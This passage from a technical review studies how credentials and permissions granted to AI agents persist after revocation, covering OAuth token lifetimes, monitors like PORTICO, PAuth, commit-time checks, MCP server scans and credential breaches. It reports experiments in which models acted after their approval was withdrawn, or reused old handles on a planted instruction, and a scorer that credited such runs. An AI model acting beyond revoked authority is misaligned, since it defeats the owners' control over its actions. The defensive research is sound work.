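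C5 is necessary because an earlier request can still take effect after every gateway has applied the revocation, as happened in Kafka. In eight cases derived from the study's own fault tests, treating revocation as complete at C3 produced seven false reports of completion, and treating it as complete at C4 produced five. The full rule produced none. But C5 covers only the listed gateways, the expected calls and the chosen period, so if observation ends at 14:02, it doesn't cover a hotel confirmation at 14:03. The quiescence protocol is meant to rule out later effects too, but it can do so only under stronger assumptions about barriers and registered paths.

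### What the models need from outside services

| Model | What the service must provide | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescence protocol (Zhu and Wang) | A barrier, a list of remaining work, and receipts | The verdict is Indeterminate |
| Effect Fence (Santos-Grueiro) | A gate that can wait for earlier requests to finish | An earlier request may take effect after the revocation |
| Heartbeat credentials (Deochake) | The parent's public key, an accurate clock, and a check of each heartbeat | A child keeps access until its ordinary token expires |
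| Withdrawal of one approval (VERA) | Checks against signed and current records of grants | A service may act on an approval that no longer exists |
| Completion stages (*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*) | Receipts from gateways and a separate way to observe effects | Nobody can confirm that the revocation is complete |

The quiescence protocol requires the most from services, because every service on the list has to cooperate. Heartbeats need less communication during a revocation, but a service must still support an additional check. A company can build these functions into its own booking worker, but it probably can't make a hotel chain do the same.

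If the hotel's system checks only a token's signature and expiry time, the company can stop renewals, but the agent keeps its access until its last token expires.

Delegated tokens must follow the same limit, because a token exchange can otherwise give the booking worker a token with a full new lifetime. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, prevents this by rejecting any delegated token that expires later than the original. It favors tokens that last less than an hour over a revocation system, and gives temporary sub-agents tokens that usually last minutes.

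The company also controls the queue, so it can put a deadline on each message. If the hotel message entered the queue at 13:58 with a four-minute deadline, it would have expired at 14:02, one minute before the worker took it. The worker would have to enforce the deadline, and a legitimate booking could expire during a busy period.

A company gateway in front of the hotel's service can do more by keeping the hotel credential, so that neither the agent nor the worker ever has it, and checking the sales lead's approval just before sending each request. This gives the company a barrier even though the hotel has none. It works only if every request goes through the gateway, and the gateway can't recall a request that the hotel has already accepted.

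Zhu and Wang allow a verifier to count expiry as evidence only if the service uses a trusted clock with a known maximum error and the time limit also covers any work derived from the credential. A hotel that finishes each booking immediately might meet these conditions. If the hotel accepts requests in the afternoon and processes them overnight, a booking may still be waiting after the token expires at 14:05. Without a status query or a receipt, the verifier can't tell whether the overnight queue still contains the sales booking, so the correct verdict is Indeterminate, however long ago the token expired.

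## Experiments with permissions that end when a subtask ends

The four-minute deadline on the hotel message would have worked only because it happened to expire before the worker took the message. Any expiry time is a guess about how long work will take. If a permission gives ten minutes of access to one extra file, a 14-minute edit loses access before it is finished, while a three-minute edit leaves seven minutes of stale access, known as authorization decay. Ending the permission when the tests pass avoids both problems.

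Ending a permission at an event, rather than after a fixed time, also makes experiments easier to control. Models and servers vary in speed, so with a ten-minute limit, an agent might try to reuse a permission before it expires in one run and after it expires in the next. An event ends the permission at the same step in every run, so experimenters can compare two systems that differ only in whether they end it. However, trusted software or a trusted person has to notice the event, and the permission stays open if the event never happens.

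### The timeout task in PORTICO

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested permissions that end when a subtask ends. The tests used PORTICO, a monitor that sits between a coding agent's language model and its tools. In the main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout parameter to a program (unrelated to a token's idle timeout). The change starts in src/api.py and has to continue into src/serialization.py.

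Before the run, PORTICO reads a task contract, a file that lists what the agent may use and when:

- From the start, the agent may edit the API file and its test, and run that test.
- On request, it may edit the serialization file and read that file's test.
- It may never read the packaging notes, change the list of required packages or use the network.
- The extra access ends when the tests pass, the subtask is complete or the current phase of work ends.

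The run then goes as follows:

| Agent's action | PORTICO's response |
|---|---|
| Tries to read the packaging notes | Denies the request |
| Requests access to the serialization file | Grants it and creates handles for the next turn |
| Reads and edits the file through the handles | Allows both |
| Runs the tests, which pass | Closes the grant and removes the handles |
| Tries an old handle again | Rejects it before anything happens |

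A handle is a short reference, such as "g0001:r1", that PORTICO looks up in its own records. It works for one task, one file, one kind of access and one grant. The request only selects a rule already in the contract, so the agent can't get the packaging notes by giving a persuasive reason.

After the grant closes, the file's name is still in the model's conversation, but the name alone gives no access. The model can't close or extend a grant by writing that the subtask is complete. PORTICO accepts that report only from a trusted source, such as a test process that PORTICO started, the software that runs the workflow, or an authenticated person. Reopening a closed grant also requires a new event from a trusted source. In an ordinary refresh loop, by contrast, the client needs only a valid refresh token and any required client credentials to get a new access token.

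### The same agent with and without revocation

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that started with the same permissions and issued the same grants at the same turns, but never closed those grants. In ten runs of each, the agent tried to read a file again after the subtask that needed it had ended. PORTICO rejected the attempt in every run, while the other system always permitted it. Both completed the task in every run.

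In six further scripted cases, the agent tried to write to a file with an old handle after the subtask closed. PORTICO executed none of the six forbidden writes, and the system without revocation executed all six. The result was the same in six cases with a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. The model used its handle once, then received a planted instruction to use it again to change a file, alter a git repository or contact an outside host.

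The two designs nearly guarantee the 10–10 split, since a system that never closes permissions will still accept them later. The equal task success is more informative because it shows that closing permissions did not interfere with these particular tasks.

PORTICO also hides closed handles from the model, but this seems to matter less than rejecting them. Another version, which showed the model a much broader set of options but applied the same checks before each action, also executed none of the six forbidden effects. It blocked more attempts than PORTICO over 20 runs (84 compared with 67), but fewer in a separate set of eight runs (39 compared with 48).

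In other tests, the stricter permissions reduced the number of completed runs. On 37 coding tasks with five runs each, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of allowed tools. A version of PORTICO that couldn't grant extra access completed 21%, so allowing requests for more access recovered most of the loss. In supplementary tests on real Python projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 cases, while the system without revocation succeeded in all 42. Some grants closed too early, and the contract offered no trusted way to reopen them.

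The main test on real projects showed no safety benefit. All six systems, including one with full access, completed all 14 tasks without a forbidden effect, so PORTICO had no misuse to prevent. Its advantage in the closure tests is therefore weak evidence of how often agents misuse old permissions when nobody prompts them to.

The samples are small, and Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs of one task as checks on reproducibility, not as independent evidence. The results also depend on hand-written contracts. When he listed the wrong file in a contract as permitted extra access, the monitor allowed the resulting violation. He didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

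Every tool call must also go through the monitor. If a shell command can reach the serialization file by another route, closing the handle doesn't protect the file. A call that PORTICO has already approved can also take effect after the handle is closed, unless the system checks the handle again just before the call executes.

### PAuth and the exact task

A contract like PORTICO's limits which files an agent can change, but not what it writes in them. For a payment, the contents matter more. An OAuth permission to make transfers may cover any amount and any recipient. An OAuth extension can attach an exact amount, but only if someone knows the amount at approval.

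PAuth, a system by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, derives the permitted calls from the wording of the user's task. Their example is an instruction to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program. Fixed rules then reduce the program to the one payment Chase should expect.
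3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a signature and a record of how it produced the figure.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches Citi's signed answer. Chase checks the signature, the $1,000 condition and the division by four, and then makes the payment.

If a malicious web page causes the agent to try to pay $301 or pay someone else, the request no longer matches and Chase asks the user.

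The test set had 100 tasks and 634 bad calls, in which the testers changed an amount or recipient, used an unrelated tool or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 bad calls and asked the user about them. As originally worded, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without an extra question. The other 29 left out a detail, such as the time for a restaurant reminder, or pointed to a file for further instructions. After the testers added the missing information, all 100 ran without an extra question.

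Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that most of the task descriptions were clear and self-contained, and that translation errors may occur on harder ones. PAuth also assumes that users read each task carefully before signing it. Every participating service needs a language model and sees the task text. Translation cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model and type of task, and each service pays this separately.

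Sharma and colleagues say that PAuth leaves no permission behind after the task, but their design doesn't fully ensure this. The rules it produces specify the call, its values and its conditions, but set no expiry time or limit on uses. A second request for the same $300 could therefore match the same rule as the first. The researchers acknowledge that an agent could replay an approved call from another session, and leave it to each service to prevent this. A payment service would still need a lasting record to stop an agent from paying the same invoice twice.

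*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more general evidence for tying approval to the task. It found that approvals kept from earlier tasks could make later attacks more successful, and that binding approvals to the task removed the increase.

### Checking authority when the change happens

An approval can stop being valid after an agent reads it but before the agent acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization to prevent this. The service that makes a change permanent checks the agent's authority in the same indivisible step as the change, so nobody can revoke the approval between the check and the change.

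Commit-time authorization also requires one approval to meet every condition by itself. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket changes, the owner gives approval 4 for version 8, and then she revokes approval 4. Approval 3 is still active and version 8 is current, so a service that checks these facts separately would allow a change to version 8 that no active approval covers.

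Santos-Grueiro tested what agents do without this protection by giving five models 18 tasks and, partway through, withdrawing the approval or changing a fact it depended on. The models had instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows the runs in which a model completed the task without authority. Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider refused some requests.

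| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The first column is partly unfair to the models, because their tools couldn't reveal some of the changes in authority. A notice made a large difference. A status tool helped much only with GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in authority in 34 of 36 runs, while the other models used it in half their runs or fewer. When the service itself checked authority at the moment an agent tried to make a change, it let no unauthorized changes through, as the design requires.

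In a separate coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models fixed bugs and published the results. After a silent revocation, a service that checked only the state of the code accepted all 12 of their unauthorized publications. With the commit-time check, it accepted none, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent then published to a test site it had separate approval to use. The instructions had mentioned the test site as an alternative, so the result doesn't show that agents would find one themselves.

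Ordinary measures of success can miss changes an agent makes after its permission is revoked. In three customer service tasks from an existing benchmark, four of the models made changes after a late revocation in all 12 runs. The official scorer gave each run full credit because it checked only the final database.

The indivisible check is harder to do when one service holds the approval and another holds the data. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation, a single-use permission for one exact change that expires after a short time. If the owner revokes the original approval, the reservation can still work until it expires. This exposure window is small, but its length again depends on an expiry time.

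The time limit also brought back the problem of guessing how long work takes. With a 100-millisecond limit, almost no changes went through on a desktop computer where 16 workers shared one client process, because a reservation typically waited 342 milliseconds before use. On cloud machines where each worker had its own process, the wait was about 21 milliseconds, and at least 95% of changes to separate records went through.

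### What this means for refresh tokens

None of these experiments tested a refresh loop. PORTICO's handles aren't OAuth tokens, and PAuth replaces OAuth's permissions with its own. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) comes closer to OAuth by adding task limits to signed access tokens and to tokens bound to a key with DPoP. The DPoP version passed all eight planned checks, including tests with a stolen token without its key and with a replayed proof. But the researchers supplied the permissions for each task, and the tests did not cover a complete OAuth authorization server.

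The results still suggest where a refresh loop would undo a limit tied to an event. If the authorization server does nothing more than stop renewing access to the serialization file once the tests pass, the current access token works until it expires. To match PORTICO, the service that holds the file would have to receive notice that the subtask has ended and reject the token immediately.

Revoking the access token isn't enough, because the next refresh could restore the permission without a new decision. The server would have to record that this permission is closed and refuse to renew it until a trusted event reopens it. The server would also have to leave the agent's access to the API file unchanged.

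Another option is to keep the refresh token away from the agent. For websites that don't support PAuth, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted proxy that holds the OAuth tokens and makes only the calls that match the task. The proxy could refresh the tokens for months without giving the agent any lasting authority, much as a standing delegation permits only short-lived task credentials. But anyone who took over the proxy would get all the access its tokens grant.

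The authorization server would also need a report that the task has ended, for example from a test runner or a project tracker. The absolute lifetime would then matter only if that report never came. A calendar sync has no last step, so its access can end only at a time limit or when someone withdraws it.

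## Measurements and surveys of credentials in deployed agent systems

A forgotten calendar sync expires only if the provider has set a time limit, and people can withdraw its access only if they know it exists. Data on whether providers set these limits and whether people know what access they have granted comes from internet scans, providers' documentation, security firms' customer records, and questionnaires. Scans show little of what happens after a login, customer records cover only organizations that give the firm access to their systems, and questionnaires record people's beliefs about their credentials, which may be wrong.

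### A scan of remote MCP servers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, looked for MCP servers that agents reach over the internet. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines instead of web pages, for traces typical of MCP and found 28,715 combinations of internet address and port. They sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. They checked 100 of these manually and found that one was not a working MCP tool server.

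Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) allowed tool use without authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.00%) required a static token or API key. A refresh loop is therefore possible only on the OAuth servers. The study didn't record whether the static keys had an expiration date.

The 40.55% is less alarming than it looks because most of the open servers in a random sample the team examined were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, was a company's customer database that let any visitor query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The percentage counts servers, not users or data, so a student's project counts the same as a bank's server.

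It may also count some deployments several times. When the team examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, it set aside 387, about a third, as duplicates. Another 32 turned out to need no authentication. The other groups may contain similar errors. The search engines also miss servers behind firewalls or on private networks, where companies are likely to keep their more sensitive tools.

### From 2,428 OAuth servers to 119

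For its security tests, the team needed servers that support dynamic client registration, in which an agent's software registers itself with the authorization server and nobody has to set it up by hand. It then removed every server that it couldn't test from start to finish:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| (All OAuth servers) | | 2,428 |
| No advertised address for automatic registration | 1,310 | 1,118 |
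| Duplicate deployments | 387 | 731 |
| No authentication required | 32 | 699 |
| Registration address did not work | 50 | 649 |
| Connection or execution failures | 207 | 442 |
| Strict enterprise access controls | 316 | 126 |
| Login completed without any action by the user | 7 | 119 |

All 119 had at least one flaw. The team's software raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 of them by hand. (The counts for the individual flaws add up to 335, so there is a small error somewhere.)

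The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, was that anyone could register a client with any callback address, which is where the server sends the authorization code. An attacker could register a client with a callback address on their own server, then send the invoice agent's user a login link. If she approved, the attacker would receive the code and exchange it for an access token. On 72 servers, the consent page didn't show where the code would be sent.

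The selection explains some of this, since only servers with automatic registration could enter the sample, and flaws in automatic registration were therefore bound to be common. The 316 servers behind enterprise controls probably belong to more careful operators, and none of them were tested. The finding that every server had a flaw therefore applies only to open, reachable servers, about 5% of the OAuth group. Zhou and colleagues limit their percentages to the 119 servers. Later, though, they note that all 1,118 servers advertise automatic registration and cite this as a sign that developers default to it. They had picked those servers for that feature, so the more informative figure is the share of all OAuth servers that advertise it, which is 46%.

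None of the nine types of flaw involves token expiry, refresh, rotation or revocation. The closest is code replay, found on six servers, in which a used authorization code can still obtain more access tokens. The tests followed each login only as far as the first access token. The researchers used their own accounts, so they could have noted each token's stated lifetime and tried a refresh. Confirming an idle timeout of 90 days would take longer, because the token has to go unused for that time.

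The flaws still matter for renewal. If the server in the attack above also issues a refresh token, the attacker has a separate grant and can keep renewing it. Reuse detection won't reveal this, because no other client has a copy of the token. Of the 119 servers, 81 also connect to another service for the user, under a second authorization with its own lifetime. The study didn't measure the lifetime of either authorization.

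### What providers document

Documentation gives the defaults that a scan can't observe. The Google values come from Google's guide for developers, its *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, and Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), a software vendor's summary of Google's rules. The values for Entra, Microsoft's login service for organizations, come from Microsoft's pages on refresh tokens and configurable lifetimes, and from Simons's post *Changes to the Token Lifetime Defaults in Azure AD* (2017), which uses Entra's former name. Spotify is included because it changed its rules this year, as its *Introducing refresh token expiration* (2026) explains. A dash marks a value that these sources don't give.

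| | Google | Microsoft Entra | Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of sources | April to September 2026 | April 2026, with older pages from 2017 and 2024 | June 2026 |
| Access token | Usually 1 hour | 1 hour, or up to 28 hours with continuous access evaluation | – |
| Idle timeout | 6 months | 90 days | – |
| Absolute lifetime | 7 days for most external apps in testing | None by default; 24 hours for apps that run inside a web page | 6 months |
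| Rotation | – | New refresh token at each use, but the old one stays valid | – |
| Effect of a password change by the user | Ends access and refresh tokens with mail permissions | Ends refresh tokens that public clients obtained through a password login | – |

For HubSpot and Salesforce, Scalekit's figures cover only the access token, so they don't show how long an agent stays connected.

The invoice agent's daily refreshes would keep it well within both idle timeouts. Companies could change Entra's refresh token lifetimes until Microsoft withdrew that setting on 30 January 2021. They must now use a separate feature that controls how often users must sign in. Microsoft does document a setting for an absolute lifetime in Azure AD B2C, its login service for consumer apps.

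Spotify's new rule would stop the agent after six months. It took effect for new apps on 18 June 2026 and for existing ones on 20 July. Spotify says the rule is meant to have users regularly confirm that they still want an app to have access. Spotify is only one company, and an interruption does less harm to a music service than to a payroll system. But it applied the limit to existing apps too, which a provider worried about complaints might have avoided.

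The effect of a password change is harder to predict. If the invoice agent reads Gmail, changing the user's password revokes its access and refresh tokens. An agent that reads only the user's calendar would normally keep its access, because this rule applies only to tokens with mail permissions. Programs built with Apps Script, Google's scripting tool, also keep their access, even if they read mail.

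On Entra, whether a password change ends an agent's refresh token depends on where the agent runs and how the user logged in. If the agent runs on the user's laptop and the user logged in with a password, changing that password ends the token. If it runs on a vendor's server as a confidential client, the token survives. An administrator's password reset ends the server-based agent's token if it is done in the Entra admin center, but not if it is done in the Azure portal. Password expiry doesn't end either token, although Microsoft wrote in 2017 that it ended tokens obtained with that password. Revoking the user's refresh tokens directly works in every case, so it is more reliable than a new password for anyone worried about an agent.

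When Microsoft replaces a refresh token, the old one stays valid, so this isn't rotation in the full sense. Parallel workers therefore don't lock each other out, but the server can't treat reuse of an old token as a sign of theft. One refresh token can also get access tokens for every service the client has permission to use.

Google allows an account at most 100 refresh tokens per client, and issuing another cancels the oldest without warning. If each worker has its own grant, which is one remedy for the parallel-worker problem, adding the 101st worker cuts off the first. Organizations that use Google Cloud can also require users to log in again after 1 to 24 hours, which interrupts any outside application that has the general Cloud permission. The application gets the usual "invalid_grant" error, with a subtype that distinguishes this case from a revoked token. Partly for this reason, Google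 tells developers not to run long server jobs on a user's credentials.

Default token lifetimes don't show what customers choose, and organizations rarely publish their choices. The UK Ministry of Justice published its own in its *Token Lifetime Policy*. The ministry keeps Entra's one-hour access tokens and refuses requests for longer ones, because it could not cut off a stolen eight-hour token before it expired. It tells developers to use refresh tokens instead.

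### Customer records from BlueFlag and Token Security

BlueFlag Security sells software that tracks which people and programs can reach a company's code. *99% of repository access tokens never expire* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports BlueFlag's findings from pooled data on the organizations it measured. Of the tokens that give access to code repositories, 99% had no expiration date, 84% allowed changes to the code, and 47% had gone unused for more than 90 days without anyone revoking them.

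These tokens belong to build tools, bots and connected applications as well as AI agents, so the 99% does not describe agents alone. The findings on agents are about permissions. In six in ten organizations with AI activity, agents used tokens that could copy every repository, and 68% of the developer and service accounts that agents worked under had administrator permissions.

"Never expire" in the headline also overstates the data, because a token with no expiration date still stops working if someone deletes it.

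A count of existing tokens also overrepresents long-lived ones. Suppose a company issues 100 one-hour tokens and one permanent token every day. After a year, it has 365 permanent tokens and, at any moment, about four live one-hour tokens. About 99% of its existing tokens never expire, even though 99% of the tokens it issued lasted an hour. BlueFlag may have counted differently, and the permanent tokens in this example are still a problem because all 365 work. But the 99% figure doesn't measure how often developers choose a permanent token over a short-lived one.

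The 47% may be more useful, because a remedy follows from it. A 90-day idle timeout would have ended those tokens automatically.

BlueFlag has a commercial interest in these results. It launched new controls for AI agents in the same week, and the announcement, Help Net Security's *BlueFlag Security adds controls for AI agents working under developer identities* (2026), uses the research to argue for them. BlueFlag's customers may also differ from other companies, for example by having more developers, more tokens or a recent security scare.

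Token Security, which sells identity security for AI agents, found that 65.4% of the agentic chatbots it studied had gone unused since their creation, while their credentials still worked. Agentic chatbots are chat assistants with working connections to outside tools and data. The figure appears in *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Help Net Security's interview with Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat. He says this happens because business users often create these chatbots as quick experiments, outside any normal access review, and nobody is clearly responsible for them afterward.

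The figure depends on how old the chatbots were. One that an employee built yesterday and has yet to launch counts as never used, as does one abandoned two years ago. The share that had gone unused for 90 days would be easier to interpret.

An idle timeout should eventually end an abandoned chatbot's access if the connection uses OAuth. But the research also found that 51% of the chatbots' external actions used hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth, and those may have no timeout. Multiplying this figure by the percentage of chatbots that are unused doesn't give the share that are both unused and have hard-coded credentials, because the 51% counts actions, and a single chatbot can have many.

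### Questionnaires on monitoring

Material Security surveyed security leaders about OAuth grants and reported the results in an article it contributed to The Hacker News. Of those surveyed, 80% considered unmanaged grants a critical or significant risk. To monitor grants at scale, 45% of organizations did nothing and another 33% used manual methods such as spreadsheets. The article also advertises a Material product that monitors and revokes grants.

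It doesn't give the number of respondents, how Material found them or the wording of the questions. The wording matters because "nothing to monitor grants at scale" could describe a company that never looks at its grants or one that reviews only its 20 riskiest applications. The 33% could be a share of all organizations, which would leave 22% of all organizations with automated monitoring, or a share of those that do some monitoring, which would leave about 37%.

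The article also claims, too broadly, that grants have no expiration date and survive password changes. According to Google's and Microsoft's documentation, both companies have idle timeouts, and a password change ends some of their tokens. The claim does hold for a server-based agent on Entra that refreshes its token every day.

Larger surveys use different questions but suggest that organizations check such credentials inconsistently. *The State of Identity Security 2026* (Aamoth, 2026) introduces a survey of 5,000 organizations in 17 countries by the security firm Sophos. In the full report, 34% of organizations said they regularly rotate or audit service accounts and other non-human identities, and 11% said they do so continually. These identities include much more than AI agents.

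A survey by SpyCloud, which sells identity security, shows why self-reported answers need caution. According to ExecutiveBiz's *SpyCloud* (2026), it covered 750 security leaders and practitioners at organizations with at least 500 employees in North America and several European markets. Of these organizations, 95% said they had adequate visibility into exposed AI and machine identities, but only 36% monitored them. At least 59% therefore claimed adequate visibility into identities they did not monitor. Some may consider a yearly inventory adequate. Respondents may also be unaware of some AI tools in their organization, such as a chatbot set up by another department, and the survey can't count those.

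### How long do agents' grants last?

Nobody appears to have published how long agents' grants last in practice, from the user's approval to the last successful refresh. BlueFlag reported percentages for expiration dates and recent use, Token Security reported them for use since creation, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test lifetimes.

The nearest substitutes are studies of leaked credentials. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) follows a set of leaked credentials that still worked in 2022. Nearly 70% of them still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% did a year later. About one in twelve of those still working in January 2025 therefore stopped working over the year. At that rate, half of the remaining credentials would still work almost eight years later.

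Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) is larger but harder to interpret. The company searched a snapshot of 224 million public code repositories and in July 2026 tested the credentials it found. The 543,699 that still worked had been public for a median of 784 days. This median doesn't measure how long a leaked credential typically keeps working, because it excludes credentials revoked before the test. GitGuardian's method avoids this problem by starting with a fixed set of credentials and recording which ones stop working.

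Neither study is about agents, and leaked credentials are a special case because their owners have a strong reason to revoke them. If so many remain valid after a public leak, credentials that nobody has reason to revoke probably last at least as long. But many of the leaked credentials may be API keys with no expiry date, so the result can't be applied to OAuth grants with an idle timeout.

The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that Apiiro, a security firm, found 2,539 credentials in settings files from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, across 1,994 public repositories. When a user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the command in a settings file, including any password or key it contains. If the user then publishes the project with that file, the credential becomes public. The count doesn't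 show how long each exposed credential worked.

The operator of a large authorization server probably already has most of what it needs to measure how long grants last. It would have to record, for every grant approved in one month, including those that ended within days, when the grant was last refreshed and why it ended. Grants still active at the end of the study would count as lasting at least until then. The operator would also need to identify which clients are agents, but today an agent that reads mail can look the same as an ordinary mail program.

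Even that study would not measure how long access continues after the work is done. That would require recording when each task ended, as PORTICO's test runner does for a single subtask. A company could make this measurement for its own agents by comparing its project tracker with its authorization server's refresh log.

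## Incidents involving long-lived and refreshable tokens

Companies rarely publish how software uses its grants until there is an incident. Six incidents from August 2025 to November 2026 provide some of this detail, but they don't show how often such failures happen, because a theft usually goes unreported when a limit ends the stolen grant in time. Much of the detail comes from the affected companies, which revised their accounts as they learned more. Nobody has repeated these attacks with different token settings, so any claim that a safeguard would have helped is inferred from how it works.

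### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, which sells sales software. Customers connected Drift to other services, most notably Salesforce, where companies keep records of their own customers. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to export data from many Salesforce accounts.

Early coverage, such as The Hacker News (2025), described a break-in at Salesloft itself. Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, later traced the theft to Drift's own cloud environment. From March to June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they copied code, added a guest user and set up workflows. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens there, according to Salesloft's statement in CyberScoop. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that the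 investigators found only limited reconnaissance in Salesloft's application environment. How the attackers got into the GitHub account was still unknown in September, according to The Hacker News (2025).

The tokens let the attackers query Salesforce as if they were Drift. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025), Google's report on the campaign, dates this activity from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers exported large amounts of data, and a single query could return 10,000 support cases, so a limit on the number of calls would have done little to prevent the theft. They then searched the exports for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Ending Drift's access did not disable a working key contained in a support case, so the affected company had to replace that key separately.

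On 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Salesforce access tokens typically last from 15 minutes to two hours, according to Scalekit, so one stolen on 8 August would normally have expired the same day. Larsen and colleagues don't say how the attackers continued for ten days, but the attackers probably refreshed their tokens, went back to Drift's environment for new ones, or used different customers' tokens on different days.

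On 9 August, the attackers also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google's report of 26 August passed on Salesloft's view that the campaign affected only customers who used the Salesforce connection. On 28 August, Google confirmed the email access and revoked those tokens, about 19 days after their misuse. It also told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The grants contained some of the damage at Google, because the tokens gave no access to Workspace accounts that their owners hadn't connected to Drift.

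Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 organizations potentially affected by the Drift breach, a figure often repeated as the number of victims. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected. The true number is probably somewhere in between, because companies have reasons to keep quiet about a breach and a connection to Drift doesn't prove that a company lost data.

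The attackers deleted their query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived. Customers had to look for unusual activity by the user account Drift connected through, but Drift's legitimate queries came from the same account. The attackers' requests were easier to identify by the names of the programs that sent them and by their network addresses, most of which belonged to Tor, an anonymity network. Apparently, nothing in the affected customers' accounts restricted Drift's tokens to Drift's own machines.

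### Vercel and Composio

In March 2026, the AI company Context.ai blocked an intrusion into its AWS environment. According to its bulletin, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), it later learned that the attacker had probably taken OAuth tokens from some of its users and used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but one of its employees used a Context.ai tool.

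According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to reach the employee's Vercel account, and from there got into Vercel's internal systems. These held customers' environment variables, which are settings where developers often store API keys and database passwords. The attacker decrypted some of the variables that customers hadn't marked as sensitive. Vercel doesn't explain how access through one outside application led to control of the whole Workspace account, so it is hard to judge whether a narrower scope would have stopped the attack.

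It is also unclear how long the stolen token worked. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to a malware infection at Context.ai in about February, whereas Arcade notes that Context.ai had not disclosed how the attackers got into AWS. Arcade adds that the tokens came from a deprecated product and Context.ai took down the product's OAuth application after the incident. Blocking an intruder's access to a server does not cancel tokens they have already copied, so the missing limit was probably revocation of the product's grants, either when Context.ai began to retire the product or when it found the intruder.

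After the breach, Vercel reviewed its logs of network requests and of who had read environment variables, and found a small number of additional compromised accounts. It also found some that attackers seemed to have compromised in ways unrelated to the breach. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's OAuth application so that other organizations could search for it in their own accounts.

Composio is a platform that connects AI agents to outside services and stores the tokens for those connections. Composio (2026) reports that credentials for about 5,040 connections leaked in May 2026, 5,001 of them to GitHub accounts. The company says this was about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies a total of roughly 1.7 million. The attacker probably also had access to a cache of 5,241 API keys that customers use to reach Composio.

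Composio says the attacker first got into an internal AI agent that monitored its infrastructure and reported failed connections. Through this agent, the attacker reached the systems that repair connections automatically, and was eventually able to run code where Composio runs its tools. These internal systems lacked a limit on how much they could reach.

In *The Composio Breach*, an article for Material Security, Kapoor (2026) instead says the attacker first got in with an employee's stolen Gmail token. Composio confirms that the attacker used employees' Gmail tokens to get into secondary systems that sent login links by email, but doesn't say this was the initial entry. Kapoor also counts all 5,241 cached keys as stolen, while Composio says only that the attacker likely had access to them.

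Composio revoked what tokens it could across about 100 services, but couldn't do so for just under 5% of connections. Google, for example, refused to revoke some tokens that a company administrator had approved, even though they were still valid. Deleting a connection in Composio did not guarantee that the provider had invalidated its token. For most API keys, end users had to ask the provider for a replacement themselves.

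Some of those users had probably never heard of Composio. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* explains that Hyperagent, an agent platform, used Composio to connect to other services. Hyperagent learned on the night of the disclosure that the breach had affected some of its customers' GitHub tokens. To help affected users check for misuse, Composio published 24 network addresses that the attacker had used and advised looking more closely at GitHub activity from 1:05 to 9:15 a.m. Pacific time on 21 May. Evidence of what the attacker did with a GitHub token was therefore mostly in GitHub's logs, not Composio's.

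### EvilTokens

EvilTokens is a phishing service for attacks on Microsoft 365 accounts. Victims log in on Microsoft's real website and complete any extra security check, unknowingly approving a session for the attacker. Microsoft then issues the attacker an access token and a refresh token.

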